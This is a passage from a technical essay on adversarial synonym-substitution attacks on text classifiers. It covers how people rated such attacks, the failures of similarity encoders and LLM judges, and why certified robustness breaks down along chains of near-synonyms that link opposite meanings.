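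4. Collect several answers for each text, and mix in some pairs with obvious answers to identify careless readers.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used a similar procedure in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten online workers compared each edited text with its original and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. They warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

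They included no pairs with obvious answers but recommend including some in future. *Sentence Smith* (2025) describes edits that could produce such pairs, such as negating a sentence, inserting an antonym or swapping two roles. A reader who says that "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" mean the same is probably not paying attention.

Marking the changes helps readers notice them, but it may also lead them to approve each change separately and miss the combined effect. Someone could accept all four marked words in "Many critics liked this sometimes amusing film" without noticing how much weaker the praise has become. A developer can avoid this by having one group read only the original and another only the edited text, then asking both groups how strongly the review recommends the film.

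Even if readers accept all 100 texts in a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident only that at least 97% of such texts keep their meaning. A set of 10³¹ texts could therefore contain 3 × 10²⁹ whose meaning has changed.

### How readers rated existing attacks

The workers gave TextFooler's texts an average of 3.28 and those of the Alzantot attack 2.70, both well below the pass mark. Morris and colleagues then looked for stricter thresholds that would match readers' judgments. Ratings of word pairs led them to require a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between a word and its replacement, where TextFooler had required 0.5. They next generated texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, at which workers agreed on average that the meaning survived. With these thresholds and a grammar checker, TextFooler's results changed as follows:

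| Texts | Average rating before | Average rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

So most of the attack's success had depended on thresholds loose enough to accept edited texts that readers doubted meant the same as the originals. A classifier that looks fragile under loose thresholds may be fairly robust when tested only on edits that readers would accept.

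The word threshold lowered the attack's success rate the most. On Yelp reviews, the rate rose from 5.3% to 74.6% when Morris and colleagues removed only the word threshold, and to 22.9% when they removed only the sentence threshold. The stricter attack also changed fewer words (11.1% instead of 18.9% in the short film reviews), so its better ratings come partly from fewer edits and not only from closer synonyms.

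Some texts can fail even when the average score is above 4. If 80% of texts scored 4.5 and the rest 2.3, the average would be 4.06, but a fifth of the texts would fail badly. A developer should therefore report the share of texts that reach the pass mark. Each text also needs several readers, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, counted an attack as a real success only if it fooled the classifier and kept the meaning similar, in the average judgment of five annotators. By this measure, TextFooler's success rate fell from 96.4% to 41.5% on short film reviews and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp reviews. TextFooler changed a smaller share of the words in the Yelp reviews (10.6%, compared with 13.2% in the film reviews), but it made more substitutions in each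 because they are much longer. The steeper fall on Yelp is consistent with changes of meaning accumulating, although the two kinds of review also differ in other ways.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked their 378 participants whether edited texts preserved the original meaning, on a scale of 1 ("no"), 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") and 4 ("yes"). The average rating over nine attacks was 2.11. The attack by Jia and colleagues, which rules out chains of substitutions, had the highest average at 2.67, still below "almost". The attack by Wang and colleagues, which can replace a word repeatedly, scored nearly as high at 2.58.

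These two attacks did better at preserving the label. Participants gave the original label to 84.2% of the texts from Jia's attack and 87.5% of those from Wang's, close to the rate for unedited texts. For the two worst attacks, they did so for 55.4% of the texts, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Native speakers rated the preservation of meaning lower than people with a limited working knowledge of English did, so the choice of readers also matters.

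### Why a sentence encoder can't enforce a budget

Human readers are too slow and expensive to check every text, so attack programs usually rely on a sentence encoder. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee tested whether this check works.

A check would have to filter substitutions like those made by the WordNet-based attack PWWS, which replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news items. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word in its context, while 75.4% matched a different sense of that word. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but "I highly urge it" is not a rewording of "I highly recommend it". A program identified the senses, so some of these classifications may be wrong, but the gap between the two percentages is very large.

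Chiang and Lee then took news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the words it had changed with synonyms, with antonyms, or with random common words. They compared each result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder and a 15-word window, as TextFooler does. The average similarity for antonyms stayed close to that for synonyms. With random common words, it was still roughly 0.80 or above after ten replacements, which is about a quarter of the words in a typical news item. Comparing whole texts instead of windows gave higher scores.

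A similarity check that scores synonyms and antonyms alike can't limit how much a text's meaning changes. Suppose the similarity is 0.97 after one replacement, 0.90 after five and 0.85 after ten, whether the new words are synonyms or antonyms. A threshold of 0.85 then accepts ten replacements of either kind. Raising it to 0.95 rejects five good synonyms and still accepts one antonym. The threshold in effect limits how many words may change, which a developer can do more accurately by counting them.

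Very high thresholds also favour ungrammatical edits that change only a word's form, because different forms of the same word have very similar vectors. The stricter version of TextFooler turned "Recall Vote" into "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" into "world oil marketed". The grammar checker should have caught such errors, but when Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per news item into the wrong form, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

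An attacker can also search for edits that fool the encoder itself. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, wrote a program that replaces at least three words with antonyms while keeping the similarity high. In a remark about a film, it changed "may please those who love movies" to "may displease those who hate movies" and "young" fans to "old" ones, yet the similarity was still 0.92. Morris also tested the encoder on sentences in which synonyms or antonyms had replaced 10% to 50% of the words. Its AUC, the probability that a check ranks a randomly chosen good edit above a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.635, compared with 0.5 for guessing. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, reached 0.710.

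Some checks split a long text into sentences and average their scores, which can hide a serious error. If nine sentences score 1.0 and one sentence with its meaning reversed scores 0.4, the average is 0.94. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) gives this averaging as one reason why BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity, scored its attacks much higher than people did. People judged that only 11% of the texts kept their meaning. In one of them, "Teck was a professional athlete" had become "Teck was a professional maid". A developer who has to compare sentence by sentence should use the lowest score instead of the average.

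### Newer encoders

Training an encoder on human judgments helps somewhat. In Chiang and Lee's tests, two encoders trained on people's similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better than the Universal Sentence Encoder did. But the one they describe in more detail still couldn't reliably detect whether a synonym had the right sense, and two strong general-purpose encoders did little better than the Universal Sentence Encoder.

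Herel and colleagues built an encoder by averaging the vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled texts. It gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.63, while the Universal Sentence Encoder gives them 0.90. When TextFooler used the new encoder, the share of attacks on Yelp reviews that fooled the classifier and preserved the review's meaning rose from 7.2% to 36.7%. But the encoder also gives "so good" and "so tasty" a similarity of 0.95, so it may respond mainly to whether a text is favourable, which could be useful for film reviews but not for contracts.

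The measure proposed in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* also has limits. The gap between its scores for synonyms and for random words shrank from 0.62 after one replacement to 0.28 after three, and random words are easier to detect than antonyms or small shifts in strength.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check that a working system used to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check accepted all 56 edits that changed the meaning. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.60. The check was worst at detecting changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as changing "must" to "should".

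Frias explains that reversing an instruction may take a single word, while rewording it faithfully often takes many, so a reversed instruction can be closer in wording to the original than a faithful rewording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two long sentences that differed only in "may be" and "may very well be" had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one was negated.

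Frias compared reversals of meaning with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best of nine encoder set-ups separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, so some newer encoders do respond to meaning. But the best threshold varied greatly with the amount of shared wording. A developer who knows how many words have changed could set a separate threshold for each number. A related fix that accounted for shared wording had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on the texts used to develop it but only 0.53 on new ones (guessing gives 0.5). These figures are rough because the test sets were small and had a single annotator.

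### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances. Mutual entailment is transitive, so if every edit in a series really produced a text that entailed the previous version and was entailed by it, the original and final texts would also entail each other.

The test is well suited to detecting changes that all go in one direction. "Most critics loved this often funny film" roughly entails "Many critics liked this sometimes amusing film", but not the reverse, so a strict test that requires entailment in both directions rejects the edited version. But it also rejects the single change from "most" to "many", so a developer who wants to keep a useful stock of near-synonyms has to relax the test.

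*BALAR* (2026) uses a relaxed version to mark answers to puzzles. A language model labels each direction as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Two texts pass if neither direction is a contradiction and at least one is an entailment. This version accepts the weakened film review but is no longer transitive. "The dog barked" passes with both "The poodle barked" and "The spaniel barked", but the poodle and spaniel sentences fail with each other because neither entails the other.

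Programs that judge entailment also make mistakes. The one Frias tested had an AUC of 0.831 on one set of texts but 0.533 on a separately written set. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short and long correct answers to the same question, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gave the date of his book. The entailment score, averaged over both directions, was only 0.291, because the short answer doesn't entail the extra detail. This problem matters less for word substitutions than for whole paraphrases, because substitutions leave the length about the same.

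### Language models as judges

A language model can be told to compare two texts for a particular purpose, and its reported agreement with people is often high. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combined several language-model judges with an entailment filter and kept a paraphrase only if all the judges accepted it. People agreed with the result for 92.4% to 98.0% of about 1,250 paraphrased questions, depending on the dataset. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate paraphrases on a five-point scale, and its rating was identical to the human consensus 83.3% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.678.

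Such figures are weak evidence that a judge can detect bad edits if the sample contains few of them. If readers reject 50 of 1,000 texts, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 95% of the time but misses every bad text. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that measures like kappa are unstable with so few failures in their sample.

Judges can also be too lenient, or disagree with each other. *YESciEval* (2025) found that a small model, Llama 8B, gave overly generous scores to scientific answers that had been deliberately damaged. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini scored how faithful paraphrases were, and their rankings correlated at only 0.46 to 0.62. GPT-5-mini rejected at most 2.1% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, but it also accepted many that GPT-4o-mini had rejected, with a reported false rejection rate of 8.4% to 52.3%.

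No published study seems to measure how an automatic judge's agreement with readers changes with the number of substitutions in a text. High agreement on lightly edited texts doesn't guarantee high agreement on heavily edited ones, because heavier editing makes more texts invalid, as *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found for edited fact-checking claims.

A developer can measure this by collecting readers' verdicts on texts with, say, one, five and ten substitutions. For each number, the developer then calculates the share of reader-rejected texts that the judge would accept. If that share rises from 5% at one substitution to 30% at ten, the judge may be good enough for single edits but not when ten are allowed. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, which a developer could run separately for each number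 of substitutions.

Models can also help decide which texts people should read. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders and found that disagreements were concentrated in the same texts. It suggests sending people the texts on which the models disagree. People should also read a random sample of the edited texts that every model accepts, because all the models might miss the same gradual weakening.

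## What a certificate implies when chains link opposite meanings

Even if readers approve every edit in a chain, the chain may join two texts that need different labels. A classifier that labels every text in such a chain correctly can't have a certificate for all of them.

### A proof by induction

Let T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ be a chain of texts, and let f be the classifier. Suppose every text except perhaps the last has a certificate, and that its perturbation set includes the next text in the chain. Then f gives all the texts the same label:

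1. T₀ has the same label as itself.
2. Suppose f(Tᵢ) = f(T₀). The certificate for Tᵢ covers Tᵢ₊₁, so f(Tᵢ₊₁) = f(Tᵢ), and therefore f(Tᵢ₊₁) = f(T₀).
3. By induction, f(Tₙ) = f(T₀).

If the correct labels for T₀ and Tₙ differ, f has mislabelled at least one of them. So any chain between texts with different correct labels contains either a text that f mislabels or a text without a certificate.

The chain from "The water is boiling" to "The water is cold" has six sentences. If the right label is "hot" for the first three and "cold" for the last three, a classifier with a certificate for each sentence gets three wrong, because it gives all six the same label. Three certificates are enough if the substitution table is symmetric, since those for "hot", "lukewarm" and "cold" cover every link in the chain.

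The argument has the same form as the sorites, but it isn't a paradox. If every step had a certificate, the classifier would satisfy the tolerance principle, and we can conclude that a correct classifier doesn't.

Jia and colleagues fix each word's list of substitutes from the original text. The argument still holds, because every text in the chain has its own perturbation set, and neighbouring sets overlap. Many of their classifier's predictions could still be certified even though the table links "good" to "terrible", because researchers certify only the texts in a test set, which rarely include reviews from the middle of a chain.

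### The band that nobody can certify

By a similar argument, some texts can't have a certificate. Suppose a perturbation set allows up to k edits, and f correctly gives different labels to two texts, x and y, where y is at most k edits from x. Then x can't have a certificate, because its perturbation set contains y, which has a different label. If the edits are reversible, y can't have one either. A better certification method wouldn't help, because the claim it would need to prove is false.

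On the temperature scale, let an edit move one step, and draw the line between "warm" and "lukewarm". The table compares a classifier that is always right with one that always answers "hot":

| Edits allowed | Words the perfect classifier can't certify | Its certified accuracy | Certified accuracy of always answering "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warm, lukewarm | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | hot, warm, lukewarm, cool | 33% | 50% |
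| 3 | all six | 0% | 50% |

With two or more edits, the useless classifier scores higher than the perfect one because certified accuracy checks the prediction for every edited text against the original's label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, note that practical evaluations neglect the true labels of neighbouring inputs, often because nobody knows them. If each edited text had to receive its own correct label, the perfect classifier would still score 33% with two edits, but the useless one would drop to 17%.

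Zhang and Sun calculate an upper limit on certified accuracy for image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they estimate the limit at 67.49% for the size of change they considered. The best method had reached 62.84% in 2023. The limit depends on an estimate of how much the classes overlap, so two decimal places are too precise. Their analysis also covers inputs whose own label is uncertain. If people disagree about whether "lukewarm" counts as hot, no classifier can be right about it every time. When one edit is allowed, no classifier can be guaranteed correct on "warm", "lukewarm" or "cool", because "lukewarm" is within one edit of each. When two edits are allowed, the same applies to five words.

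The band resembles Williamson's margin for error, under which we can know that a word applies to a case only if it also applies to very similar cases. In both, a guarantee about one case covers its neighbours but doesn't give them guarantees of their own. For example, a certificate for "hot" ensures that "warm" gets the same answer, but it doesn't give "warm" a certificate. But Williamson's margin exists because we don't know where the boundary is, whereas the band would remain even if a law fixed the boundary at 54 °C. A developer can also make the band narrower by allowing fewer edits.

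#### How far apart opposites have to be

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier's answer is constant within a distance ε of each of two points, and it gives the points different labels, the points must be more than 2ε apart. Similarly, if the answer is constant within k edits of each of two texts with different labels, the texts must be at least 2k + 1 edits apart. Otherwise some text on the shortest route between them would be within k edits of both and would need both labels.

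WordNet links "good" to "bad" in four steps: good–sound–heavy–big–bad. If a perturbation set allows two steps along this path, "a good film" and "a bad film" can't both be certified with different labels, because "a heavy film" is in both phrases' sets. If it allows only one step, this path causes no conflict.

A developer can therefore check a table before training anything, by searching for pairs of words that need different labels and are 2k links apart or less. Under Jia and colleagues' rule, k is 1 for each word, so these pairs are opposites that share a substitute. The rule also lets all the words in a review change at once, so whole reviews can conflict too. Two reviews of the same length with opposite verdicts can't both have correct certificates if, at every position, their words are identical or share a permitted substitute.

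### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino and colleagues deal with the band by adding a label, ⊥, that lets the classifier decline to answer on inputs too close to a boundary. They call a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs within distance ε of each other, it gives both the same label or answers ⊥ to at least one.

Their network decides when to abstain by giving ⊥ a score of its own. Let yⱼ be the highest score among the ordinary labels, and let Kᵢ be a limit on how much the score for label i can change per unit of distance. Then

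y_⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε among the other labels i.

The score of ⊥ is the score another class would need to overtake the top class if every score changed in the worst possible way. Suppose both limits are 1 and ε is 0.5. If "hot" scores 2.0 and "cold" scores 0.5, then ⊥ scores 1.5 and the network answers "hot". If the scores are instead 1.4 and 0.6, then ⊥ scores 1.6 and the network abstains.

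The networks in the paper classify images, but software for texts can similarly return a label only when it finds a certificate. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes that one can make any classifier globally robust by having it abstain wherever it isn't known to be stable. On the temperature scale, a classifier that certifies against one edit would abstain on "warm" and "lukewarm". The nearest words with different answers are then "hot" and "cool", three steps apart, so no change of one or two steps can turn one answer into the other.

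The induction fails here because "agree or abstain" isn't transitive. "Hot" is related to ⊥, and ⊥ to "cold", but "hot" isn't related to "cold". The relation is reflexive and symmetric, so it is a tolerance relation, like near-synonymy. A chain can still lead from boiling water to cold water, but the classifier abstains somewhere along it.

With this solution, one edit can still change the classifier's output from "hot" to no answer, which matters if someone wants to evade an automatic filter. The abstaining region also has a sharp edge, which separates "hot" from its near-synonym "warm". Because a classifier that always abstains is globally robust, developers have to report how often their classifier answers.

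If there are more than two labels, the classifier can sometimes give a partial answer instead of abstaining. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let a developer list which labels' regions may border each other without an abstaining region between them. With the labels "hot", "tepid" and "cold", the list might allow {hot, tepid} and {tepid, cold} but not {hot, cold}. Near the boundary between "hot" and "tepid", the classifier could then guarantee that the answer is one of those two. In their experiments on images, this reduced the number of rejected inputs. It doesn't help when the only labels are "positive" and "negative", because a guarantee that the answer is one of the two gives no information.

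### When a classifier ignores too much

A classifier that cannot abstain and must keep its answer the same across a wide set of perturbations has to ignore some changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied these invariance errors, in which a small change alters an input's true label but not the classifier's answer.

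They used images of handwritten digits and a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87%, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they tried to turn each digit into another one, and asked 40 people to label the results. For 88% of the 50 images edited by hand, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited images. It agreed with them on 63% of 100 images from an automatic method, which changed people's answers less often.

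The proof behind the 87% was correct, but it was a mistake to assume that changes of that size leave the digit the same. Ordinary test scores didn't reveal the mistake because the test set contained few images that fell between two digits. Training for robustness also made the problem worse. Among automatically edited images that people read as a new digit, an undefended network gave the same answer as people on 51%, while five robust networks did so on 8% to 27%. The edits went beyond what three of those five were designed to resist, however.

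A better distance helps only up to a point. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone with such a distance could label a new input by finding the nearest labelled example. The same should hold for texts, so a developer can't expect to define the limits of a perturbation set perfectly with a general measure of similarity.

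#### The trade-off in language models

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in language models. They call a model fickle if it changes its answer when it shouldn't, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when it should change it. One obstinate model classified two questions about "the difference between analog and digital" systems as duplicates, and still did so after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

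They trained models with SAFER, the random-substitution method of Ye and colleagues, and attacked them in two ways. One attack replaced any number of words with synonyms to change the answer. The other replaced a single word with an antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and whether two Quora questions are duplicates:

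| Model and task | Attack | Success after ordinary training | After SAFER training | After balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Synonyms | 36.6% | 10.6% | 25.7% |
| BERT, MNLI | Antonym | 57.5% | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | Synonyms | 30.9% | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | Antonym | 55.9% | 67.2% | 33.0% |
| BERT, Quora | Synonyms | 21.2% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| BERT, Quora | Antonym | 44.9% | 50.1% | 16.2% |

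SAFER training made the models much less fickle and somewhat more obstinate. Accuracy on unedited text hardly changed (84.0% to 83.8% for BERT on MNLI), so checking only accuracy and synonym attacks would have missed the increase in obstinacy. The last column shows results for Chen and colleagues' remedy, which trains the model to treat synonym versions as close to the original and antonym versions as far from it. It reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training, but its gain against synonym attacks was less than half as large as SAFER's.

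These results don't show how much of the obstinacy comes from chains. The synonym lists included words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, apparently in ordinary word vectors, where opposites can be close together, so some of the harm may come from opposites listed directly as synonyms. The trade-off also depends on the kind of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, they found the trade-off for the Quora questions but no significant one for MNLI.

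Larger models can also keep giving the same output when the meaning changes, even without training for certificates. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, made small changes to 50 programming problems, such as replacing "max" with "min", and gave them to six models that were then among the best. Only 54% of the resulting programs failed the original problem's tests. Even that figure probably overstates how often the models responded to the changes, because 8% to 15% of programs written for the unaltered problems also failed. In one chain, "characters" became "scalars", "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes", and all six models kept writing the same program. That case is less clearly an error, since a sensible programmer might also assume that the odd word was a mistake.

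The opposite error also persists. Tran found edits that turned right answers to science questions into wrong ones, even though a judge model rated the edits as equivalent in meaning. One kind of edit changed about fifty answers for each model but left accuracy almost level, because it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Developers should therefore count changed answers as well as compare averages.

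### Preserving the label without preserving the meaning

A defender of certificates can reply that a classifier only has to give the right label, not track meaning, and that a label such as "positive" or "negative" is much coarser than a review's meaning. Jia and colleagues set out to allow substitutions that "ought not to change the label". Ye and colleagues go further and expect all the edited texts to have "the same semantic meaning", and Bouri and colleagues choose near neighbours "to preserve semantic consistency". But all three methods test whether the label stays constant.

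The reply is correct but incomplete. The film review whose "cheesy" creature became "dorky" is still negative, so a certificate that covers both versions is sound. Even an antonym can leave the correct label unchanged. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does after "great" becomes "bad". Some of the antonym attacks in the table will therefore have succeeded without exposing an error. A certificate is sound if every text in the perturbation set has the same correct label, so a chain that never changes that label does no harm, however far the meaning drifts.

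The reply works best when there are few lines and the text is far from all of them. On the temperature scale with one edit allowed, two labels leave two words without certificates. Three labels, each covering two neighbouring words, leave four. If every word has its own label, none of the six can have a certificate. The finer the labels, the closer the task comes to preserving meaning itself, and the less a certificate can cover. A certificate for star ratings or for the urgency of a medical complaint needs a much narrower set than one for "positive" and "negative".

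The assumption that every text in the perturbation set keeps its original label can fail for texts near the boundary between labels, even when there are only two labels. A review that barely recommends a film may stop recommending it after four substitutions that each weaken the praise slightly. If the perturbation set includes the resulting text, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer. A strongly positive review can absorb more of these substitutions, but it may also stop being positive if the set doesn't limit how many words can change. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, readers gave the original label to texts from Jia and colleagues' attack slightly less often than to unedited reviews, which suggests that most of those texts kept their original sentiment but some did not.

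It also fails when someone uses the certificate for a different purpose. A set that is sound for sorting reviews into positive and negative may include both "most critics loved it" and "many critics liked it" as interchangeable, but a program that checks whether an advertisement has quoted the critics fairly has to tell them apart. If a developer reused the set for this program, the certificate would still be mathematically valid, but the right answer can change from one phrase in the set to another.
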